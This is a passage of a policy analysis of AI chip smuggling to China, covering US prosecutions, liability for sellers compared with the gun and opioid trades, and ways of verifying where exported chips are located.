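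On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked the company to the Super Micro case. They added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of those companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed itself is not a defendant in the case.

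The new indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some smuggled chips twice. Epoch treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so if some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the Super Micro servers, Epoch's estimate of diverted chips is too high. The overlap can't exceed the 50,000 missing chips, and it may be much smaller, because front companies may have imported the servers under their own names.

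### What courts have established

An indictment contains what prosecutors think they can prove. A guilty plea settles only the counts against the person who makes it. Sun's plea is therefore strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but much weaker evidence of how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

| Case | Scale, as alleged unless admitted | Alleged start | First charges or plea | Known outcome |
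|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles freight forwarders | Exports over almost three years | October 2022 | August 2025 | Charges against two people |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | May 2023 | March 2026 | Charges against three people |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million | 2023 | September 2026 | Charges against one person |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips exported, two shipments stopped | September 2023 | November 2025 | Charges against four people |
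| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced to China | October 2023 | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million exported or attempted | October 2024 | October 2025 | Guilty pleas from Hsu and his company, charges against two other people |

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases by December 2026. It also mentioned some judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence in one case. Taiwanese prosecutors filed a separate case over B300 servers on 24 August.

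In five of the six cases in the table, more than two years passed between the alleged start of the smuggling and the first charges. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, so by the time prosecutors act, the first smuggled chips are no longer the best available and have already done much of their useful work. The main reason to prosecute this late is that it can still stop a ring from smuggling the next generation.

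### How the techniques compare

| Technique | Chip case | Counterpart in arms trafficking |
|---|---|---|
| A front company buys for a hidden customer | Janford Realtor, Operation Gatekeeper | Straw purchase |
| A seller's own staff arrange the sale | Super Micro | Corrupt dealer, or an officer who sells from the armoury |
| A foreign company poses as the final user and ships the goods on | Super Micro, EarthMade | Re-export in breach of an end-user certificate |
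| Smugglers forge papers for a sham user | Zheng, Kelly and English | Forged end-user certificate |
| Workers change labels and falsify customs descriptions | Operation Gatekeeper | Removal of serial numbers, in part |
| Smugglers show replicas to inspectors | Super Micro | No common one |

Arms traffickers used a foreign buyer's name in much the same way in 1999, when a network around Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, bought about 10,000 assault rifles from Jordan in the name of the Peruvian army and parachuted them to the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. Jordan had papers from what looked like a legitimate government customer, as Super Micro's compliance team had papers from Company-1, but in both cases the papers were only as reliable as the people who signed them.

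Relabelling has a different purpose for chips than for guns. Gun traffickers file off serial numbers so that police who recover a gun can't trace it to the buyer. The SANDKYAN labels were meant to get the chips out of the United States, and they hardly mattered after that because American agents were unlikely to see the chips again. A paper label also leaves the electronic identifier inside the chip unchanged, so an inspector who could switch on the chip would be able to identify it.

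Gun traffickers have little use for replicas, because arms exporters seldom visit a buyer after delivery. Nuclear inspections are a closer comparison, because inspectors have to consider whether a fuel assembly is a dummy. Whoever set up thousands of fake servers must have expected someone to count them. The inspections therefore made extra work for the smugglers, even though the August audit did not expose them.

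Two of the largest sources of trafficked guns are theft from owners and lost state stockpiles, but none of these rings stole its chips, and no state has lost a stockpile of them. An eight-chip server is heavy, and most are in guarded buildings whose operators would notice a missing rack. This could change as cloud companies replace the millions of chips they have bought since 2022. Used H100s would then pass to brokers and small firms, as old army rifles do, and second-hand dealers are less likely than Nvidia or Super Micro to have compliance departments.

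### Weights in the hands of authorised users

Model weights can also leak through someone who has permission to hold them. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted its licence terms, but someone posted them online. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

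Like the certificates for the Bulgarian missile, these agreements relied on the recipient's promise. One careless or dishonest recipient was enough to leak each model, whereas smugglers had to move billions of dollars of servers to give China a useful amount of computing power. Mistral had watermarked the copy. Like a gun's serial number, a watermark can help trace a leak to its source, but it can't bring the file back.

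Unlike chip makers, developers can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on their own machines. They risk diversion only when they give the weights to a cloud host, a government or a customer that insists on running its own copy. Nvidia has to hand over a chip to sell it, so it always depends to some extent on what the buyer does next.

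## Seller liability: making legal firms answer for where goods go

Every smuggling ring in the American prosecutions needed a legal company to sell it chips. Seller liability requires such companies to refuse or report suspicious orders and penalizes them if they don't. A smuggler knows that the goods are going to a forbidden buyer and lies about it, but a seller may have been fooled, careless or complicit, and investigators can't always tell which.

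In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called companies in this position gatekeepers, because they can prevent an offence by withholding their goods or services. They are also easier to punish than smugglers. A large server maker has assets and a reputation to lose, and it can't quickly dissolve and reopen under another name.

### How much a seller has to know

Suppose a server maker sells servers to a Malaysian company, which sends them on to China. Under strict liability, the server maker pays a penalty no matter how carefully it checked the buyer. Under a negligence standard, it pays only if it skipped a check that a reasonable seller would have made. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew, or came close to knowing, where the servers would end up.

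American judges often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a visit to the buyer's data centre costs $20,000, there is a 5% chance that the buyer is a front, and the diversion would do $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $2.5 million, so skipping the visit is negligent. But nobody can say how much damage 100 servers diverted to China would do, so a court would struggle to apply the formula.

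American export law combines strict liability with a knowledge standard. BIS can fine a company for shipping goods without a required licence even if the company thought it didn't need one. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, though it had maintained that the sales were legal.

If the declared destination needs no licence, as was true of Malaysia until November 2026, the seller breaks the law only if it has "knowledge" of the real destination. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this requirement protects Nvidia and the server makers once a distributor has resold their products. Since the November rule, anyone who ships advanced chips to Malaysia without a licence breaks the law, whatever they believed, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American-owned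 companies. If a seller obtains a licence based on a buyer's lies, its liability still depends on what it knew.

The legal definition of knowledge, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint, includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and lets officials infer awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. The same standard applies to banks that finance a deal. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller can rely on the customer's word until a warning sign, or "red flag", appears, and must then investigate. The seller must also not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the product.

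BIS's basic list of red flags includes a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer who declines installation or training, and a freight company named as the final destination. The orders that EarthMade allegedly took from two Malaysian shipping companies fit the last one. In May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run them.

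Penalties are already large enough to deter a seller, provided BIS can prove a violation. A server maker that earns 11% on $2.5 billion of diverted sales makes $275 million. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion to make those sales unprofitable on average, and the law allows a fine of twice the value of the goods, which here is $5 billion. Proof is harder when a seller can plausibly say that the buyer deceived it.

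A seller that turns down a suspicious order doesn't generally have to tell BIS. The three men who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers in 2023 could try another seller after the first one refused.

### Gun dealers

In a 2000 report, the firearms agency ATF found that 1,020 of about 83,200 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers, or 1.2%, had sold 57% of the crime guns it traced to active dealers in 1998. Some of these sellers were simply large shops, and a trace doesn't show that the dealer did anything wrong. But regulators could cover the sellers of more than half of these guns by watching about a thousand businesses.

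A gun shop in West Milwaukee, Wisconsin, had sold over half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after purchase. In May 1999, following bad publicity about its record, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2006) compared police recoveries before and after the change. They found that the number of new crime guns from the shop fell by about three-quarters, and the number from all dealers fell by 44%.

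These figures also suggest that few buyers went to another dealer. If a shop with 55% of the market loses three-quarters of its sales and no other dealer picks them up, the total falls by 41%, close to the drop the researchers found. But the researchers counted only new guns, so some criminals may have bought older ones instead. An old pistol works nearly as well as a new one, which isn't true of chips.

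The improvement didn't last. In 2003 Congress restricted the release of ATF's trace data, and Webster and colleagues later found that the flow of new guns from the same shop to criminals roughly tripled afterward. This fits the idea that publicity had kept the shop careful, but other things also changed over those years.

Undercover stings on gun dealers had mixed results. In 1998 undercover officers in the Chicago area told dealers that they were buying for someone else, and the city sued the dealers who sold to them anyway. Webster's team found that the supply of new guns to criminals in Chicago then fell by 46%. After similar stings, the supply declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary, Indiana.

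In a 2009 study of state oversight, Webster and colleagues compared more than 50 American cities, using ATF traces from 2000 to 2002. They measured how often police recovered a gun from someone other than its buyer within a year of its sale in the same state. This kind of trafficking was nearly two-thirds lower where states licensed dealers, required records and inspected shops regularly. The study is weaker evidence than the Milwaukee study because it compares cities at one point in time, and states that inspect gun shops differ from other states in many ways.

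In 2005 Congress blocked most lawsuits against the gun industry over crimes committed with guns, with exceptions for sellers who knowingly break the law or hand a gun to someone they should recognise as dangerous. In 2015 a jury awarded nearly $6 million under those exceptions to two police officers shot with a pistol from the West Milwaukee shop, though the parties later settled for less.

Manufacturers are better protected than shops. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The justices held that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the makers helped those dealers break the law. By similar reasoning, a chip designer probably wouldn't be an accomplice just because it knew in general that some resellers were dishonest.

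### Opioid distributors

Since 1971 a federal regulation has required drug distributors to tell the DEA about suspicious orders, which it defines as orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. A distributor can therefore break the rule without knowing what happened to the drugs. Chip sellers generally have no comparable duty.

For decades the distributors mostly ignored this duty. The largest, McKesson, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from Colorado customers between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them. It had already paid $13 million in 2008 over the same failure, and in 2017 it paid another $150 million, about seven hours of its revenue.

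Much larger penalties came from lawsuits by states and cities. In 2022 McKesson and its two main competitors finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years. It also required them to set up a clearinghouse that combines their shipping data, so a pharmacy can no longer hide its total by splitting orders among them. The settlement came long after the peak in opioid prescribing, so it can't show what the reporting duty would have achieved if companies had obeyed it.

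Better evidence comes from Florida, which acted against the last legal sellers in the chain. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices worked there, many in cash-only clinics. The state made pain clinics register, and police and the DEA raided them. In July 2011, a new law barred most doctors from dispensing the strongest painkillers. Florida's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52% between 2010 and 2012, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

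The new OxyContin tablet, introduced in the same period, explains part of that fall. To account for this, Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues (2016) compared Florida with North Carolina, which received the same tablet. They estimated that Florida had about 1,000 fewer deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months than if it had followed North Carolina's trend. The study can't separate the effects of the new law from those of the raids, and other differences between the two states may have affected the estimate.

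### What Nvidia knew

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. He pointed out that one of the company's large systems weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack, but smugglers can ship a system that heavy by air freight.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. Huang replied that the earlier statement "was not a lie", because he had believed Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was not diverting chips.

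His own timeline makes that defence harder to accept. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed for diversion. Nvidia later noticed that Megaspeed didn't want it to examine some of the boxes in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, about a month after Huang had said there was no evidence. The investigation was a red flag, though not proof, and so was Megaspeed's reluctance to have the boxes examined. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors haven't charged Nvidia.

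There were earlier warnings about Megaspeed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts how it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. Three weeks earlier, BIS had extended its controls to Chinese-owned firms everywhere. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars of chips. If investigators show it was really a Chinese company, the shipments needed licences from the start, and BIS could fine the shippers without proving what they knew.

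A criminal case would still depend on what the seller knew. In 11 hours of questions at a private House interview, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to committee counts reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those answers could reflect evasion, poor memory or a large company in which other people handle the details. Emails would be better evidence, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

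Critics also cite Nvidia's sales through Singapore, but a Singapore invoice is a poor warning sign by itself. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its $130.5 billion revenue to customers there but shipped less than 2% there, so more than $20 billion of goods went elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, and this must be true for most of that amount. At the prices in the Super Micro case, all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 would have cost about $2.8 billion, roughly an eighth of the goods shipped elsewhere. A seller therefore has to look at who receives the goods.

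### Which companies could check

Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips and which cloud companies it certifies, but it often sells through server makers, which know more about the buyer and the delivery address. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors below the server makers, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and many more scattered resellers around the world. Liability should work best on chip designers and server makers, which have compliance staff and a lot to lose, while a small reseller can go bankrupt before it pays a large fine.

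A buyer refused by one seller can still buy from another. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. One possible source was Aivres, which can buy chips inside the United States without a licence even though it is the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. A duty to report would have helped more than a duty to refuse, because BIS could have warned every seller at once. The drug distributors' test might also have caught the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case, because its purchases grew so fast.

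BIS already puts a heavier burden on chip factories. In October 2024 Taiwan's TSMC cut off a Chinese design company after a chip it had made for that customer turned up in a Huawei processor. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the following January, BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise, for example because an approved designer ordered it. BIS therefore doesn't have to prove what a factory such as TSMC suspected. Factories must also send BIS quarterly reports on certain customers. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

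### Proposed duties and the industry's objections

After the Super Micro indictment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called for stronger due-diligence laws and urged Congress to restrict Chinese companies' purchases of chips inside the United States (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026). Current law focuses on export, so a Chinese-owned buyer in California breaks no export rule until the chips leave the country.

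Avellar and Grunewald propose a more detailed plan. For high-risk orders, sellers would have to identify a buyer's real owners, directors, data-centre addresses and intended use, screen them against government blacklists, and sign a statement that they had resolved any red flags. Independent auditors would check that sellers had done this, and BIS would compare the files with shipping records to find unreported customers. Based on judgment rather than testing, they rate these checks as moderately effective because a sophisticated buyer could still get past them.

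Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. As introduced in 2025, it would also make licence holders report credible information that someone had diverted a chip, much as drug distributors must report orders. The bill passed a House committee in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and by November lawmakers were negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

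Chip companies object that such duties are expensive, that they can't see what happens after a resale, and that they would lose sales to foreign competitors. The cost looks small for large orders. A $100,000 investigation of a buyer who wants 100 B300 servers adds about 0.2% to a $55 million purchase. The same investigation would add a much larger percentage to an order for two servers.

The resale objection is stronger. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Axios' *DOJ* said that millions of controlled processors were in use at businesses, homes and schools. No designer can track them all. But in the biggest known cases, single customers ordered new servers in bulk, and sellers can investigate such orders before shipping.

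Huawei makes too few chips for many refused customers to switch to it soon, but lost sales will be a greater concern if Chinese production grows. American competitors such as AMD would face the same duties.

Liability can also make sellers too cautious. After the opioid settlement, pharmacists complained that distributors were cutting off legitimate orders for controlled drugs. Banks, which face penalties for missing money laundering, filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could read closely. BIS has far fewer investigators, so it would need a high reporting threshold, such as orders above a few hundred chips, and software to sort the reports.

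The Council on Foreign Relations article warns against outsourcing any enforcement to private companies. A seller earns money on each order it approves, and the drug distributors neglected their duty for decades when nobody checked. The gun and opioid evidence supports liability mainly where regulators inspected sellers, sued them or shut them down.

### Companies that host model weights

Developers often store model weights with cloud companies, and some license those companies to run the models for customers. The export category for weights no longer exists, so a host has no special export duty to protect them. Its obligations come mostly from its contract with the developer.

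The knowledge standard suits hosts badly. A chip seller chooses to ship an order and can ask who the buyer is, while a host whose weights are stolen has usually not agreed to the transfer. Negligence would fit better, because a court could ask whether the host limited which employees could open the weights, kept access logs and noticed large transfers out of its network. The law could also require hosts to report suspicious transfers to the developer and the government. A report might come too late to stop the theft, but it would warn the government that somebody else has the model.

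Damages would be hard to collect. Someone harmed by a cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used the stolen weights and couldn't have managed with another model. The harm might also exceed the host's assets. A company with $50 million in assets has no financial reason to guard against a $1 billion loss as if it would have to pay the full amount. Governments could require hosts to meet a security standard or carry insurance before accepting the most valuable weights, rather than rely on lawsuits after a theft.

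A general storage provider often can't tell whether a customer's encrypted file contains a model, so strict liability would punish it for something it could not prevent. The law could reasonably require it to act once the developer identifies a stolen copy. Meta, for example, asked websites to remove copies of its leaked Llama model.

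## End-use checks: finding out where a delivered item is

A seller that vets a buyer can still be deceived, and a buyer who was honest at the time of sale can resell the goods a year later. An end-use check verifies, after delivery, that an item is where the buyer said it would be and in the hands of the declared user. Vetting before delivery might have raised doubts about Janford Realtor, the Florida property firm that allegedly bought chips for China. But Megaspeed had real data centres holding tens of thousands of chips, and only a count could show that others were missing.

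### Certificates and visits in the arms trade

Arms exporters have mostly relied on end-user certificates, which traffickers can forge and genuine buyers can ignore. In 2000, United Nations investigators reported that Bulgaria had approved exports based on more than a dozen forged certificates from Togo. The weapons went to UNITA, an Angolan rebel army under a UN embargo. A call to the Togolese government would have exposed the forgeries before anything shipped.

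A call would not have helped with the hand grenades that Switzerland sold to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004. The Emirates had promised not to pass them on, but gave some to Jordan, and in 2012 they turned up in Syria. Switzerland then began requiring buyers to accept inspections after delivery, and its officials carry out a few in most years. Germany made its first such visit in 2017, to India, and reported nothing missing in its early checks. These samples are tiny, and each buyer had agreed to the visit and had time to prepare. A government that plans to give rifles away can also buy them from a country that doesn't inspect.

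Blue Lantern is the US State Department's programme for checking the end use of commercial arms exports. Embassy staff check some buyers before the department grants a licence and others after delivery. In recent years the department has completed a few hundred checks a year, compared with more than 20,000 licence applications. Roughly a fifth to a third of the checks have had unfavourable results. An unfavourable result can mean diversion, but it can also mean that a buyer refused to cooperate or had no record of the order.

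The department picks transactions that already look suspicious, so these results are weak evidence about arms exports in general. Suppose it checks 1.5% of licences and a quarter of the checks find a problem. The overall problem rate would be about 0.4% if the unchecked licences had no problems, and 25% if they had problems as often as the checked ones.

The Pentagon runs a separate programme, Golden Sentry, for weapons that the government sells or gives away. Staff must count the most sensitive items, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, by serial number soon after they arrive and then every year. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that these counts were overdue for about $1 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion of such equipment sent to Ukraine. The reasons included a small embassy staff, limits on travel in a war zone and poor data. The inspector general didn't investigate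 whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so the overdue counts are not evidence of theft.

Two months later the Government Accountability Office found that officials had sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine, which makes it harder to know when a count is due. The Pentagon had also given Ukrainian soldiers barcode scanners to report from places where American staff couldn't go. This increased the number of weapons counted, but the recipient was counting its own stock.

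A completed check shows only that an item was in one place on one day. If a missile is missing during a war, inspectors also can't easily tell whether it was fired or sold. Chips are easier to check because they aren't used up and normally stay in the same building for years, so a missing chip needs an explanation.

### Six ways to check on a chip

In their paper on verifying chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of checking where chips are, and they think all six could be working within about a year. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms and professional brokers would all find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and low if a moderately well-funded adversary could. These ratings, like their ratings of checks on buyers, are their own judgments.

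| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use, here or in similar fields | Access to the buyer's premises or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Largely | None beyond existing records |
| Site visits | High | Yes | Full |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Largely | Limited, mostly for installation |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | Largely | Limited |
| Random return requests | High | No | Limited |
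| Timing a chip's reply | High | No | None |

In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through its licence, invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipt. Tracing can confirm that an American company isn't itself selling to a banned customer, but it is weak against smugglers, because they write many of the documents.

Inspectors need a list of what should be in the building they visit. BIS's records total past shipments but don't show current stock, and only data centres with a special pre-approved status have to keep inventory logs and report them twice a year. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case also suggest that the high rating depends on what inspectors do when they arrive. Avellar and Grunewald want them to check staff against a list of names submitted in advance, examine the serial-number stickers and make sure the machines run. The strongest test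 they mention is to switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key, which a replica can't do.

BIS has few officers in Asia, and even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the resource gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the visits, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Checks also need a penalty for refusal. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS puts a foreign company on a warning list if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and can begin the process of blacklisting it after another 60 days. Beijing had shown little urgency about the checks until refusal carried these penalties. That December, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the warning list after officials had been able to check them.

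Cameras cost less than visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands. At a data centre, the main danger is that the owner replaces the live feed with AI-generated video. Using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage makes this harder, as does placing each camera in view of another. The IAEA's cameras aren't sold commercially. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows unpredictable instructions from the auditor, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

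Iraq also shows the risk of relying on inspections of declared sites, as the IAEA did when it missed the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Similarly, cameras at a data centre in Johor would not reveal a second warehouse that the owner had not declared.

BIS would make random return requests by picking serial numbers and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or trade office. If 37% of a buyer's chips were missing, as Nvidia found at Megaspeed, five requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 5% were missing, BIS would need about 60 requests for a 95% chance.

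The burden on honest owners should be small. They already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 processors, and BIS could lend them substitutes. A smuggler could fly a chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within the deadline, but would first have to find that chip among thousands and get it back from the customer who bought it. The method needs a registry of chips and their owners, which doesn't exist, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake chip.

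### Timing a chip's reply

The sixth method uses the speed of light, and works as follows:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than light travels in half the time the reply takes. Light covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a reply within that time puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which reduces the distance to 1,000 km. However, 1,500 km is the safer limit, because an evader could use radio links, in which signals travel at almost full speed.

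A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in a Chinese data centre, because even the coast of Hainan, in southern China, is about 1,900 km away. It is harder to confirm that a chip is in Taiwan, since Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, a round trip of 2.5 milliseconds by fibre. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell countries apart, but not neighbouring warehouses.

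A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip may have a poor connection. No reply is even weaker evidence, because a chip that is switched off, in storage or on a cargo plane can't respond. The method therefore doesn't detect diversion in transit. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China without ever running in Southeast Asia. Timing checks would have shown only that thousands of chips never came online, and someone would have had to ask why. Still, a rule that every chip must respond within, say, 60 days of delivery would have prompted that question by July 2025, when the real servers had been gone for about two months.

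A smuggler could try a relay. A computer in Malaysia receives the landmark's number, forwards it to the chip in China and passes the signed answer back. The computer can't sign by itself, so the signal still has to travel to China and back, which takes about 25 milliseconds by fibre between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The trick works only if the landmark tolerates that much extra delay. Rajaraman and colleagues express this as a formula:

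distance a relay can hide = speed of light in fibre × (longest time accepted − fastest honest reply) / 2

Every millisecond of delay that a landmark tolerates therefore lets a smuggled chip be about 100 km farther away without being detected. A landmark has to tolerate some delay because replies pass through the server's software and the public internet, so response times vary even when nobody is cheating. Repeating the measurement helps, because a chip that is really nearby will answer quickly at least sometimes in a few hundred attempts, while a relayed chip never can. Smugglers could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries.

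A stolen signing key is more serious, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A laptop in Malaysia could then sign for a chip in Shenzhen and answer in a few milliseconds, because the landmark measures the distance to the key rather than to the chip. Each chip has its own key, so a ring with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless it stole them from the manufacturer. Ansari argues that governments should ask for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is too much to expect. Such hardware works well with return requests, because an inspector holding the chip could see that someone had opened it.

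### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its tracking software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring chip health. According to Nvidia, a data centre's owner installs a program on each server that collects readings and has the chip sign them, and Nvidia's servers check the signatures daily or on request. TechInformed cited a Reuters report that the software would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

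On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

Nvidia offers the signed identity check only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the check doesn't cover the chips that made up much of the early smuggling or the ones that Washington now licenses for China. The program runs on the owner's machine, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the owner can disable or remove it. So Nvidia will learn where cooperative customers keep their chips, but it will have to follow up on the others in person. It says it will continue visiting customers after delivery.

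### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write some form of checking into law. In July 2026, four months after a House committee passed it, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill was expected to include it, according to a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip measures to the final defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but last year Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure removed from the bill.

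How much the Act would achieve depends on what the Commerce Department requires. As drafted, it would let companies comply through facility inspections, signals from the chips or their own attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted attestations alone, chips would have the same protection that failed for Swiss grenades, because an attestation is much like an end-user certificate.

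### A chip that stops when it loses contact

In November 2026 Rajaraman and colleagues proposed a stronger system, 5G CATS, which would put a mobile-phone radio and a lock inside the chip's package. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed phone company. The chip would answer regular timing checks through that cell and receive a short-lived permit to keep computing each time it passed. If the checks stopped, the permit would expire and the chip would halt until it passed again.

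The direct radio link bypasses the server's software, which reduces the variation in honest reply times. In the team's simulations, reply times over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough by their formula to hide a relay almost 4,000 km away. With a low-delay version of 5G, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay 260 km away, and every check relayed from 300 km away failed. About one honest reply in a thousand would still miss the chosen time limit, so the system would report a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If honest failures are independent, that would raise a false alarm in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks.

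These results come from simulating one chip in an otherwise empty cell, and the team hasn't simulated a planned cross-check against the phone company's records. The system also needs new hardware, so it can't help with the millions of chips already sold. Its main advantage is that it would address the gap in timing checks. A chip in a crate would still go undetected, but it wouldn't work when it reached the buyer in Shenzhen.

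### Objections to tracking chips

Some customers worry about privacy. A timing check reveals a chip's identity and rough location but nothing about the work it is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use and how busy each chip is, which an outsider could use to tell when a company is training a model. Nvidia replies that the program can't change anything on the server and that customers can inspect its code. Complying with the Chip Security Act would not require this extra data.

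A second worry is security. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that, under the bill's text, it cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that confines a chip to certain places. Under that text, the Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand 5G CATS. This matters for security because an attacker who took over the permits in 5G CATS could shut down a data centre, whereas one who took over a landmark could falsify a chip's location.

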